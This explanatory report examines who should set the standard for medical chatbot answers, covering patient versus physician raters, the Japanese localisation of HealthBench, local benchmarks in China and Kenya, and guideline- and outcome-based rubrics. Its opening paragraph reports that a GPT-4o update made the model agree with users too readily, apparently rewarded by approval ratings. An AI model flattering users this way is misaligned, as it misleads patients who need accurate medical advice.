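In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model agree with users too readily. The company later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may have contributed. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The raters were also judging a general chatbot's replies to their own messages, which gave them more reason to enjoy agreement than a patient has when reading an answer to someone else's question. Still,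 the episode is a reason for caution about using approval as a reward.

Patients' preferences can also change when they learn more about their options. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn list several examples. Among men with benign prostate disease, 40% fewer wanted surgery once they knew about the risk of sexual dysfunction. In a British trial, the share of women with abnormal menstrual bleeding who had surgery fell from 48% to 38% when they received written information and an interview about what mattered to them. In a Toronto trial, information reduced the share of patients with stable angina who preferred surgery from 75% to 58%. A label from a patient who hasn't had such information records what she wants now, which may not be what she would want if she understood the choice.

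This last objection is a reason to inform patients before they rate anything, not to exclude them. Informing them makes each label slower and more expensive to collect.

The other objections apply to physicians too. Four in five of them missed the myth about skin, and nothing suggests that they are unaffected by a confident tone. In ClinAlign, physicians agreed with ordinary users only somewhat less often than with one another, so users can't have been choosing on wholly different grounds. Patients also sometimes supply facts that clinicians lack, as the knee-pain study showed.

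### What each group can judge

Suppose a 72-year-old man with atrial fibrillation asks a model whether he should take warfarin. The model recommends that he start, explaining that the drug reduces the risk of stroke by about 65% but can cause serious bleeding and requires regular blood tests.

**Accuracy.** A physician or pharmacist, unlike the patient, can check the 65% against the trials and notice the missing question about his other medicines. But Alonso-Coello and colleagues cite data suggesting that clinicians predict which of their patients will bleed on warfarin no better than chance. A physician's judgment is therefore much more reliable on what the trials found than on whether this man is likely to bleed.

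The clarity of an answer depends on whether the man understands it. Physicians can point out jargon, but those who have used the word "anticoagulation" for 20 years are poorly placed to judge how it reads to someone who hasn't. Asking patients to rate clarity isn't enough, since a misleading answer can seem clear. It would be better to ask them what the answer said and have a clinician check whether they got it right.

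**Acceptable risk** is for the man to judge. The physician can tell him how likely a stroke and a bleed are, but she can't know from her training how much he would mind each.

A nurse who runs a warfarin clinic knows part of the burden of treatment, including how often patients miss their blood tests and why. The man knows another part, which is that the clinic is two bus rides away. Alonso-Coello and colleagues mention that patients have valued life on warfarin at as little as 0.92, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. In a standard gamble, that would mean accepting an 8% risk of death to be free of the drug and its inconvenience. Few physicians would guess that anybody minds it so much. Nurses might come closer. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn note that other health professionals often have deeper conversations with patients than doctors do.

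**Respect.** The people an answer addresses or describes can best judge whether it talks down to them, but they won't all agree. There was an age gap among Google's consumers, for example. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) uses data that include 589 people's ratings of 2,230 excerpts of communication between doctors and patients. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.287, and age was the characteristic most strongly related to how people rated.

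A preference label for the whole answer combines judgments of these five qualities. If a physician and a patient choose different answers, the physician may have spotted an error while the patient objected to the blood tests, and both may be right.

### A physician's guess and a patient's statement

Physicians may consider what their patients want when they compare answers, but their labels can still misrepresent patients' values. A physician who prefers the answer that recommends warfarin might mean that she would take it herself, that she would recommend it to a patient like this one, or that she thinks most patients would want it. Alonso-Coello and colleagues considered the first two different enough that they planned to assign physicians at random to answer one or the other. The third is a prediction about other people, and it can be badly wrong.

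Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn call this kind of mistake a preference misdiagnosis. In research they cite, doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer would name keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would name living as long as possible, compared with 59% who did. The article gives no sample sizes for these surveys, and Mulley has received royalties from a company that distributes decision aids for patients. Still, a gap of 64 percentage points could arise by chance only in a very small survey.

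Their example is Susan, a 78-year-old woman with heart failure and breast cancer, who has a mastectomy on her doctor's advice. She later learns that a friend chose hormone therapy instead because the friend expected to die of something else before the cancer troubled her. Susan bitterly regrets the operation but tells nobody, so her doctor never learns of the mistake. By contrast, mixing up her biopsy with someone else's would have led to an inquiry.

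Training on physicians' labels can hide the same mistake. Another physician can catch a wrong dose in a model's answer, but one who assumes, as the model does, that Susan wants surgery will mark the answer as good. The answer will also score well on a test whose rubrics come from physicians.

When doctors don't know what patients want, their choice of treatment may also depend on what is available locally. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn report that in 2010 the rate of artery-opening procedures for stable angina varied almost tenfold between 152 local health trusts in England. They attribute such variation to uncertainty about patients' wishes and about what treatments achieve, which lets local resources influence the decision. A physician on a panel may therefore mistake the usual practice at her hospital for what her patients prefer.

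A patient's statement about his own values is a different kind of evidence, because his doctor has no independent knowledge of those values with which to correct him. The statement can still be ill-informed, and it may change next month. The doctor can also point out that it conflicts with something else the patient has said.

Most patients on a panel wouldn't be making that kind of statement, though. A healthy woman of 25 who picks the cautious answer about warfarin is guessing what a man of 72 would want, just as the physician is. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn argue that data about priorities must come from people who are actually ill, because hypothetical preferences are of dubious value. Alonso-Coello and colleagues instead excluded people who already had atrial fibrillation, because those who have made a decision tend to defend it, and recruited people who might soon face one. Either group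 gives a better picture of how patients' values vary than a physician's guess does, but neither shows where this man falls within the range.

The simplest way to learn a patient's preferences is to ask. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes a proposal by Kathleen Creel and colleagues for programs that detect disease in scans. Before the examination, patients would answer a short survey about whether they would rather risk unnecessary treatment or a missed tumour. The doctor would then combine their answers with the probability the program calculated. Patients in focus groups preferred this to versions that left the doctor out.

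When a patient consults a chatbot at home, no doctor is there to ask about his preferences, so the chatbot would have to ask. It could instead guess them from his age or ethnicity, but results from Xu and colleagues suggest that this may not work well. A language model trained on the text and descriptions of the raters predicted people's ratings of doctors' communication less accurately than a simple method that ignored the text and used only an ID for each rater. People's individual tastes were apparently more informative than their demographic group. A model that asks the patient how he feels about strokes and bleeding doesn't need a panel of raters to guess his answer. Whether it learns to ask still depends on the panel, because raters may prefer an answer that simply tells him what to do.

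## Does a panel's judgement hold in another country's health system?

The best answer for the woman with the swollen calf would depend on whether she lived in Boston, Osaka or a Kenyan village, although a clot would be equally dangerous in all three places.

In Osaka, she should dial 119 for an ambulance. That is a difference of fact, which anyone can look up. In the village, the nearest ultrasound machine might be six hours away, so she couldn't follow advice to have a scan within the hour. That is a difference of resources, and a nurse at the local clinic will probably know more about it than any document records. Suppose the journey would cost her family a month's income and the most likely cause is still a strained muscle. Whether she should go is a question of values, and doctors who agree on the odds and the cost can still answer it differently.

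A criterion such as "tells her to get a scan today" combines all three. The physician who wrote it may have assumed one health system without noticing.

### What had to change for Japan

Localisation means rewriting questions and criteria to fit the drugs, institutions and guidelines of a particular country. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) localised 79 HealthBench conversations between a chatbot and patients or other lay users. The table gives some of their replacements.

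| Part of the answer | Original | Japanese version |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | 191 or 192 (Brazil) | 119 |
| Crisis support | American helplines | The health ministry's "Mamorou yo Kokoro" |
| Blood-pressure stages | American Heart Association | Japanese Society of Hypertension |
| Where to go for screening | The insurer's list of approved providers | Providers arranged by the municipality, employer or health insurer |
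| Anticoagulant to cover a break in warfarin | Enoxaparin | Unfractionated heparin |

Most of these are differences of fact, but the blood-pressure row also reflects a value judgement. The experts who wrote the guideline Japanese doctors follow had to decide how much treatment is worth accepting to prevent a stroke. A developer who switches to a different guideline's blood-pressure stages therefore also adopts the values of the committee that wrote it.

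Changing a drug's name isn't always enough to adapt a case to another country. Hisada and colleagues briefed their physicians with a case about cough syrup that was originally written in Italian. Changing only the drug's name would have made the rubric penalise an accurate statement about the Japanese product's ingredients.

In an invented version of this case, the Italian syrup contains no antihistamine, and the rubric deducts 6 points from any answer that says it does. A translator then replaces the Italian syrup with a Japanese one that does contain an antihistamine. The rubric now deducts 6 points for a true statement that might stop a drowsy patient from driving. To keep the penalty's purpose, the criterion would have to deduct points for naming an ingredient the Japanese syrup doesn't contain.

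### How much of the foreign panel's work survived

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first made a plain Japanese translation of the conversations and their 1,030 criteria. It then searched the web for Japanese sources, such as medical societies and package inserts, and drafted a localised version. For each case, a specialist physician decided whether to keep the plain translation of each criterion, accept the localised draft, rewrite the criterion or delete it. Two other physicians reviewed the result without knowing where each criterion came from, and the research team, which included physicians, settled the remaining disputes. Eight Japanese physicians did the specialist and review work.

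The specialists accepted the draft for 80.7% of the criteria, kept the plain translation for 14.5% and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. The 4.4% mainly shows how often they were dissatisfied with both versions. It does not mean that about 95% of a foreign panel's judgement holds in Japan, because GPT-5.5 had already done most of the adapting. The plan also allowed a specialist 30 minutes per case, or a little over two minutes per criterion, which favours accepting a fluent draft.

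The final 1,022 criteria give a better idea of what carried over. Of these, 240 have the same text as the plain translation and another 231 differ only in wording, which together make up 46%. At least 335 (33%) changed to fit Japanese health care. The rest are general improvements, additions, and changes that the two language models sorting them didn't classify consistently.

These shares don't apply to HealthBench as a whole, because the researchers chose conversations to vary in how much localisation they seemed to need. GPT-5.5 had rated only 30 of the 300 candidates usable without changes beyond translation.

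The reviewers' objections also suggest that the specialists sometimes kept foreign criteria too readily. For 14.1% of the criteria that the specialists had kept as plain translations, at least one reviewer asked for a change, compared with 5.0% of the accepted drafts.

A panel's values show most clearly in the points it assigns to each criterion, and only 14 criteria received new points. Japanese physicians may have agreed with the original panel's priorities, but the procedure would have preserved those priorities even if they had disagreed, because GPT-5.5 had instructions to leave the points unchanged and nobody asked the physicians to set new ones. JHealthBench-L therefore mostly combines Japanese facts and institutions with the priorities of HealthBench's 262 physicians. To find out whether Japanese physicians have different priorities, researchers would have to give them only the conversations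 and ask them to write their own rubrics.

More than a third of the issues found in quality control were defects in the original rubrics, unrelated to Japan. In one conversation, a breastfeeding mother with postpartum depression asks when to take her sertraline, an antidepressant, to feel less groggy. The rubric awarded 7 points for suggesting that she might split or skip doses if she became too tired, but deducted 10 points for recommending such changes without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first. Hisada and colleagues attribute the contradiction to HealthBench's merging of several physicians' criteria. They resolved it in favour of the more cautious view by changing the +7 to −10.

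### The same ranking from different verdicts

The researchers then tested 18 language models on both versions. Each model answered every conversation three times, and an automatic grader applied the criteria. The average score was 0.424 with the translated version and 0.451 with the localised one.

The models' order also changed little. Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), was 0.817. This means that only 14 of the 153 possible pairs among the 18 models swapped places. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 came first and second both times.

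The gaps between models' scores changed more. Weblab-MedLLM, which its developers adapted with material from Japanese medical papers, textbooks, guidelines and exams, scored 0.039 below Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the translated version and 0.117 below it on the localised one. A Japanese hospital using the translated version to decide whether the local model was good enough would have judged it much too favourably.

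To isolate the effect of the criteria, Hisada and colleagues took the 44 cases in which the conversation was the same in both versions and graded identical answers twice, once with each set of criteria. Because automatic graders are not perfectly consistent, 7.3% of verdicts changed even where the criterion was identical. Where the text of the criterion differed, 17.7% changed, and for the adaptations specific to Japan, 25.5% did. After allowing for the grader's inconsistency, roughly one verdict in ten on the modified criteria depended on which version was used.

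Not every flip corrects a mistake about Japan, because some of the modifications repair the original rubrics. The researchers checked the grader against physicians only on the localised version, so its accuracy on the modified criteria in their translated form is unknown.

In one conversation about sudden chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119 for an ambulance and not to drive, and mentioned #7119, a Japanese advice line. The answer scored 0.51 under the translated criteria and 0.84 under the localised ones, although only four of the 25 verdicts changed. The translated rubric required a Brazilian emergency number and penalised the answer for not telling the user to take aspirin. The correct emergency number is a matter of fact, but whether a layman with undiagnosed chest pain should take aspirin before help arrives is a medical judgement,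 which is harder to check.

The criterion about the emergency number was worth 9 points. None of the 54 answers from the 18 models met it in its translated form, while 48 met it in its localised form. (The other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number.)

This case shows why a ranking can be stable even when individual verdicts are wrong. If every model loses the same 9 points, their order stays the same. Other errors help some answers and hurt others, so they partly cancel out over a thousand criteria. The models' localised scores also ranged from 0.285 to 0.627, a much larger spread than the difference in average score between versions.

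Hisada and colleagues say the average changed little because new credit and the removal of false penalties partly offset each other. That can't be right as worded, because both raise a score. Some answers must also have lost credit under the localised criteria.

### Wrong verdicts as rewards

A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better may be able to tolerate such errors. They matter more in training, which compares several answers to the same question, so results on other questions don't cancel out a mistake on that one.

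Suppose a rubric awards up to 30 points, including 9 for the correct emergency number. Answer A gives 119 and scores 15 points on the other criteria. Answer B leaves out the number but is more detailed elsewhere and scores 18.

| | Localised rubric | Translated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Score of answer A | 24/30 = 0.80 | 15/30 = 0.50 |
| Score of answer B | 18/30 = 0.60 | 18/30 = 0.60 |
| How often the trained model gives A | 88% | 27% |

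The last row uses the earlier formula, with β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often. The translated rubric neither rewards nor penalises the Japanese number, and the missing reward is enough for the more detailed answer to win. If the model gave the Brazilian number to a Japanese user, it would earn the full 9 points.

Penalising correct statements pushes a model away from them more directly. After criteria were adapted to Japan, answers triggered those with negative points 7.1 percentage points less often. A method like ClinAlign's could spread such mistakes to questions no physician has read.

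A model can learn many local facts without a local panel. Swallow is a family of Japanese models made by training Alibaba's Qwen3 further on Japanese text. The two 8-billion-parameter versions met more of the criteria adapted to Japan than the original Qwen3 of the same size, by about 17 and 18 percentage points. The 32-billion-parameter versions gained only 6 and 8 points, and the 6-point gain could be due to chance. But a model that has learned Japan's ambulance number, 119, from Japanese text may still stop giving it if later training rewards something else.

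### An earlier estimate with no physicians

In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to assess all 5,000 HealthBench conversations. No Japanese physician checked its judgements. Gemini classified 82.1% of the conversations as directly applicable to Japan, but only 39.1% of what the paper calls rubric criteria.

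The second figure probably counts whole rubrics rather than single criteria, so it doesn't show that most of the panel's judgement fails in Japan. The counts behind it add up to 5,000, while HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, so Gemini apparently gave one label to each conversation's whole rubric. Rubrics average nearly ten criteria each. If each criterion independently had a 9% chance of not fitting Japan, about 61% of rubrics would contain at least one that didn't. Criteria that don't fit probably tend to occur together, in which case the same 61% of rubrics would imply that more than 9% of criteria don't fit.

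The examples are more informative than the percentages. A user with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes asked what to eat, and GPT-4.1 recommended tofu, natto, fish and lean meat. The grader failed the answer on one criterion, partly because it hadn't mentioned foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. The criterion reflected a different food culture rather than a disagreement about diabetes.

Another rubric accepted short-term, unsupervised use of clobetasol, a strong steroid, for scalp psoriasis. Gemini judged this inappropriate in Japan, where the drug is available only on prescription. The user had said they couldn't afford to go back to the clinic, and replacing the drug's name wouldn't solve that problem. A Japanese rubric would have to cover what people should do if they need a prescription but can't pay for the visit, which involves both resources and values.

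### Tests written from inside a health system

Instead of adapting a foreign rubric, developers can ask local clinicians to write the questions and criteria. In China, 141 licensed physicians wrote and checked the 2,500 cases in *ClinConsensus*. They worked from a reference list of 73 general criteria, many of which depend on place:

- in an emergency, tell the user to call 120
- don't suggest drugs that China's regulator hasn't approved
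- send patients to the level of hospital that suits their condition
- where relevant, explain what public insurance covers and mention programmes such as free check-ups for people over 65
- follow Chinese guidelines first, then East Asian ones, and justify any use of guidelines from further away

The last item is partly a decision about whose guidelines have authority. If Chinese and European guidelines recommend different treatments, an answer based on the European one needs justification, regardless of which has the better evidence. That may be sensible, since Chinese guidelines are more likely to suit Chinese patients and hospitals, but another panel could have put the strength of the evidence first.

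The best of 11 models, GPT-5.2, met 52.1% of the criteria. Physicians at leading Chinese hospitals wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, and these met 34% when other physicians scored them. An automatic grader scored the models, but it was stricter than physicians, so the difference in graders doesn't explain the models' lead. The physicians' low score doesn't show that they know less than GPT-5.2 about treating patients in China, because a list of 30 criteria favours long answers and busy doctors tend to write short ones.

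The cases also don't show how a foreign panel would have judged the same answers. *ClinConsensus* limits its own claims in the same way, and says the test would need new validation for use in another health system.

Hisada and colleagues describe HealthBench-BR, a Brazilian benchmark that takes its questions from official clinical guidelines. Its standard therefore comes from the people who wrote the guidelines, rather than from a panel comparing answers. This works well for questions about which drug or schedule the national guidance recommends, but less well where the guidance assumes equipment that a clinic doesn't have.

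Resources matter most in the Kenyan work. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* used 507 cases drawn at random from 5,107 clinical scenarios produced in Kenya. Kenyan clinicians and five language models answered the selected cases. Panels of physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 in 11 areas, without knowing who or what had written them.

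The clinicians' average was lower than every model's in nine areas. They averaged 2.86 for following guidelines, compared with 4.25 to 4.72 for the models, and 3.16 for limiting the extent of possible harm, compared with 4.29 to 4.68. The clinicians did much better on relevance to the local context than on either of these, and it was one of only two areas in which their answers had more than a 90% chance of a rating of 4 or 5. The models apparently scored higher there too, since the two groups' averages were close only for irrelevant content and demographic bias.

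The raters scored written answers, and a plan can read well even if nobody could carry it out. A physician at a large hospital might give full marks for ordering a blood test that a rural clinic can't do, and mark down a nurse who left it out for that reason. Local cases include local conditions in the question, but the scores reflect those conditions only if the raters know them too. The scores would be more convincing if clinicians from the kind of clinic described in each case had separately marked which steps were possible there.

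### OpenAI's claim about local context

In June 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to tailor its answers to the local healthcare context than the company's older models or physicians did. In that comparison, described earlier, a separate panel of physicians rated the models' and physicians' answers.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how often each group failed, or which countries the questions, writers and raters came from. Those details could change what the result means. A cardiologist in Houston who answers a question from Nairobi is an outsider to the user's health system, even with internet access. If most of the writers were in that position, the model did better than outsiders, which is easier than doing better than local doctors.

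The raters' countries matter even more. A physician who doesn't know the user's health system can see that an answer gives no emergency number, but she may not notice that a given number is wrong, that the recommended drug isn't sold in the user's country or that the nearest clinic has no laboratory. These errors are especially easy to miss in a confident answer full of local names. OpenAI's network covers 60 countries, but it may have only one or two physicians in many of them.

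## Can guidelines or patient outcomes take the place of the panel?

A physician in Houston may not know which drugs a Kenyan clinic should use first, but she can look this up in Kenya's treatment guidelines. A developer could also skip the physician and base the scoring criteria directly on the guidelines. *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (Mutisya, Gitau et al., 2025) proposes a version of this for training medical models.

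Mutisya and colleagues object that HealthBench's criteria rest on expert opinion, which ranks low in medicine's usual hierarchy of evidence, below randomised trials and systematic reviews of them. If a developer trains a model with rewards based on such criteria, the model may pick up the habits of one region or the quirks of individual physicians. They expect more harm in poorer countries, because HealthBench has few questions on neglected tropical diseases and some of its criteria don't match local guidelines.

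One proposal would link every criterion to a dated version of a guideline, give more weight to criteria with better evidence, and let local circumstances override the general rule. Patient outcomes would later feed back into the rewards.

The weighting would use GRADE, a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is, from high to very low. As *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026) describes it, the study design sets the starting rating, which is high for randomised trials and low for observational studies. Raters then lower it if, for example, the studies are flawed, contradict one another or involved a different kind of patient. Deciding how strongly to recommend a treatment is a separate step, in which a guideline committee also considers harms, costs and what patients want.

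Weighting rubric items by the certainty of their evidence is risky because an important action can have weak evidence behind it. Suppose a rubric for sudden chest pain gives 9 points for calling an ambulance and 5 for taking aspirin. Large trials support aspirin for heart attacks, but nobody has randomly assigned people with chest pain to go without an ambulance. If a developer multiplied the points by 1 for high certainty and 0.25 for very low, aspirin would keep its 5 points and the ambulance would drop to 2.25. Someone would have to use their own judgment to override the result, as a panel would.

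*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Mutisya and colleagues ran no evaluation. There is therefore no model trained their way to compare with one trained on physicians' opinions.

### How much of the physicians' opinion is already in the guidelines?

Replacing physicians' criteria with guidelines would change little if physicians mostly write down what the guidelines recommend. HealthBench Professional is OpenAI's test built on clinicians' own conversations with ChatGPT. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) looked for support for all 1,135 of its criteria in guidelines and similar documents.

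| Result | Criteria | Share of the 985 clinical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by a passage in the guideline | 881 | 89.4% |
| Absent from the guideline | 67 | 6.8% |
| Contradicted by the guideline | 28 | 2.8% |
| Guideline reports no consensus or a gap in the evidence | 9 | 0.9% |
| Not clinical, such as formatting | 150 | – |

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, identified the non-clinical criteria, and the researchers checked all 150 by hand. The model then matched the other criteria to passages, and the researchers inspected the results. They assumed that at most 3% were wrong, so they reduced their claim from 89% to 86%.

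This counts against the idea that a panel's criteria are largely personal quirks, at least for medical facts and decisions. But it tests the criticism only indirectly, because Mutisya and colleagues were writing about the original HealthBench, where most of the users are lay people. The check also didn't record how certain the evidence was, so a supporting passage may rest only on expert opinion. And because there are so many guidelines, a search for support will often succeed even where another guideline recommends the opposite.

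The check also doesn't assess which criteria a panel chose or how many points it gave them. In the swollen-calf example, panels P and Q used the same two criteria, but their different points would train models to give the woman opposite advice. For both panels, the check would have found support for the criterion on emergency care and excluded the one on missing details, because Kaul and Khurshid counted requests for context as non-clinical.

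Kaul and Khurshid see the high figure as a bad sign. They suspect that physicians faced with an abstract grading task defer to documents instead of drawing on experience, and they note that studies of actual practice found only 55% to 60% agreement with guidelines. But this gap is weak evidence that physicians write rubrics that differ from what they believe, because forgetfulness also lowers agreement in practice. A doctor who forgets to order a recommended blood test might well include it in a rubric.

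Their stronger evidence concerns the original HealthBench. In 5,105 cases, two physicians and GPT-4.1 each judged whether an answer was factually accurate, and the physicians disagreed with each other in 1,258 (25%). OpenAI had concluded that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves. Kaul and Khurshid show that this agreement doesn't establish how accurate either was. Depending on who was right in the disputed cases, GPT-4.1 could have been 66% accurate and physicians about 88%, or GPT-4.1 could have been always right and physicians 78.5% accurate. A developer can look up whether an answer is factually accurate, so a vote among physicians is a poor way to settle it.

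### Letting software write the criteria

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, automated the whole process for one disease. They started with the lung-cancer guideline of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. Software collected the papers the guideline cites and followed their references two steps further back. For each question, a language-model agent specified the relevant patients, treatments and outcomes, searched this collection, and wrote criteria from what it found. The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria.

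The automated verdicts matched the consensus of five senior clinicians 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. That is good agreement on whether answers met the criteria, but it doesn't show that the clinicians would have chosen the same criteria or cared about them equally.

GAPS also relies on its designers for decisions that a panel would otherwise make. It divides desirable content into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have, and errors into four levels of harm. One error at the worst level reduces the score to zero, however good the rest of the answer is. Many clinicians would probably approve of that rule, but it doesn't come from the lung-cancer guideline.

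The method is least reliable when no guideline directly covers a case, such as that of a pregnant woman with several hazy nodules in her lungs. There were only seven questions of this kind, and GPT-5 averaged 0.45 on them, compared with 0.72 on plain factual questions. For these seven, the agent had to infer the right answer from related evidence, so a low score may mean that the model was wrong or only that it reasoned differently from the agent. Chen and colleagues write that human validation remains essential.

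Google researchers applied the idea far more widely. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) used Gemini models to turn 436 entries in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, into thousands of patient scenarios with grading criteria. Physicians didn't write the individual criteria, but the researchers used physicians' ratings to calibrate the automatic grader.

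Nine primary care physicians wrote treatment plans for 200 of the scenarios. The grader judged 50.5% of their plans consistent with the reference work before they saw an AI's recommendations and 70.0% afterwards. Much of the gain came from fewer omissions. But this kind of score penalizes sensible departures from the reference, and Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians often have good reasons to depart from standard advice, such as a patient's other illnesses or wishes.

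### Guidelines have panels too

Guidelines are themselves written by committees. The NCCN treats every recommendation as category 2A unless marked otherwise, which means the panel agrees on it but has only lower-level evidence. BMJ Best Practice also includes expert opinion where evidence is scarce or equivocal. A developer who takes criteria from these sources is still relying on a panel that someone else chose.

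The questions about a developer's panel therefore also apply to the guideline committee. Its members may have financial ties to companies whose drugs they assess, which is why guideline bodies ask them to declare their interests. Some bodies, including England's NICE, appoint lay members, but a committee of only specialists may give little thought to how hard it is for some patients to travel to a clinic.

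Committees also reach different conclusions. Bergamaschi and colleagues used 82 topics for which BMJ Best Practice keeps separate American and international editions because recommendations differ by region, among other topics. From these pairs of editions, they built 731 scenarios in which the recommended care differs, such as a different first-choice drug or diagnostic threshold. The international editions draw on American guidelines as well as British, European and others, so they don't represent any one country. Some of the differences may reflect prices or which drugs are licensed, and others may come from committees that read the same trials but valued the results differently.

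The 2018 American cholesterol guideline relies on such a judgement. It supports starting a statin in people whose coronary arteries contain more calcium than those of 75% of their peers. Trials can measure how many heart attacks statins prevent at each level of risk, but they can't establish that a daily pill becomes worth taking at the 75th percentile.

The same guideline relies mainly on LDL cholesterol, although many researchers consider another blood test, apolipoprotein B, a more accurate measure of risk. Kaul and Khurshid suggest that the newer test may have been too expensive to use across whole populations in 2018. By 2021, a Canadian guideline had given the two tests equal standing. How much to pay for greater accuracy is a value judgment, and it can change with the price of the test.

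A guideline's recommendation can depend on who sits on the committee. In the Nova Scotia interviews, patients on average considered warfarin worthwhile for a smaller benefit than physicians did. If the true benefit lay between the two groups' thresholds, a committee of average physicians would advise against the drug and a committee of average patients would recommend it, even if both cited the same trials and gave them the same GRADE rating. A model trained on either guideline would also learn that committee's threshold.

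Guidelines still have an advantage over a developer's panel when the committee discloses its members, its methods and the studies it relied on. A critic can then see which trial supports a recommendation and who voted for it. Finding and summarising studies may also need fewer people in future. *GUIDE* (2026) reports a test on four NICE guidelines for eye disease in which software accounted for 71% of the working time and experts for the rest, though the software missed some information without alerting the experts.

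Dates also matter, which supports one part of Mutisya and colleagues' proposal. Bergamaschi and colleagues found clinically relevant changes in the American editions of 140 topics between December 2025 and September 2026. An undated criterion could reward an outdated treatment for a long time before anyone noticed.

### Training on what happened to patients

Kaul and Khurshid want developers to rely less on guidelines and opinions and more on records of which treatment a patient had and what happened afterwards. They argue that a physician never sees how her patient would have done on a different treatment, so her experience is a limited guide to what works. Guidelines simplify and can take years to update.

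One published example is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure whose feet were swollen as a side effect of diltiazem, a heart drug. The furosemide she was taking to remove the fluid was lowering her potassium. Her physician replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, a service that cites guidelines and other medical literature, recommended more furosemide and two additional drugs. A single success can't establish that her physician's plan was the best, but it shows how advice that fits the heart failure guideline can miss the cause of a patient's symptoms.

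Developers have hardly begun to use patient outcomes. In Kaul and Khurshid's survey of medical models, the only ones trained on real treatment outcomes were small models that process sequences of events in health records rather than language. They counted 16 reusable tests of treatment decisions that used real outcomes among 4,609 published evaluations of language models in medicine.

Better treatment plans don't guarantee healthier patients. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a randomised trial in primary care in which an AI system improved the quality of treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failure within 14 days. A panel that graded only the plans would have reported a success, though the trial may have missed a small benefit or one that takes longer to appear.

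#### Late outcomes, and only for the treatment given

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a comparatively easy case because hospitals record so much about these patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) divides treatment into four-hour periods. In each period, doctors choose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. A five-day stay contains 30 such decisions but only one final outcome, and the record doesn't show which decisions helped or what would have happened with other doses.

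For these reasons, Pei and colleagues trained their language model to imitate doctors' past choices instead of training it on outcomes. The model proposed several doses, and a separate program trained on outcomes picked one. Using past intensive-care records, they estimated that this system would do better than the doctors had, but no patient has been treated on its advice. The doctors' habits also remain in the system, because the second program can only choose among doses that the language model suggests.

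Outcomes are much harder to track when someone consults a chatbot at home. If the woman with the swollen calf closes the app, the developer will probably never learn whether she had a clot.

#### Sicker patients get more treatment

Records can also mislead because doctors don't assign treatments at random. In this invented example, a drug lowers the risk of death for both severely and mildly ill patients, but doctors give it mostly to the severely ill.

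| Patients | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

A model trained only on the bottom row would learn that the drug nearly doubles the death rate. Statisticians call this problem confounding. They can correct for it when the records show how ill each patient was, but doctors often act on something they never write down.

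Randomised trials avoid the problem, and Kaul and Khurshid would test models by having them predict trial results. But trials often exclude people with several illnesses, and they measure the average effect on a group rather than the effect on one person. There are also no trials for most of what people ask a chatbot, such as how worried to be about a rash.

#### Which outcomes count?

Suppose perfect records showed that a course of chemotherapy adds four weeks of life but brings ten weeks of nausea. Before training, someone still has to decide how bad a week of nausea is. If it counts as losing 0.3 weeks of life, the treatment comes out one week ahead (4 − 3), and the model would learn to recommend it. If it counts as losing 0.5 weeks, the treatment comes out one week behind (4 − 5), and the model would learn to advise against it.

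An outcome measure that counts only survival gives no weight to nausea. Such a measure would reflect what doctors think patients want more than what patients actually want, because doctors in research cited by Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn greatly overestimated how many people considering chemotherapy would make a long life a top priority.

Some researchers combine outcomes with clinicians' judgement. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) trains a liver-cancer model by rewarding both treatment that follows guidelines and accurate predictions of survival. A model that predicts survival accurately may still not identify which treatment would help a patient live longer. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) draws the goals of treatment from texts such as discharge summaries. Clinicians write those summaries, so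 their view of a good result would shape this reward too.

### What evidence can take over

A Chinese test comes closest to a working version of Mutisya and colleagues' first step. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) linked every criterion containing a medical claim to a passage in a dated source. Software flagged criteria whose source was too weak or didn't fit the patient, and physicians revised them. Anyone who doubts one of these criteria can read the passage instead of asking who wrote the criterion.

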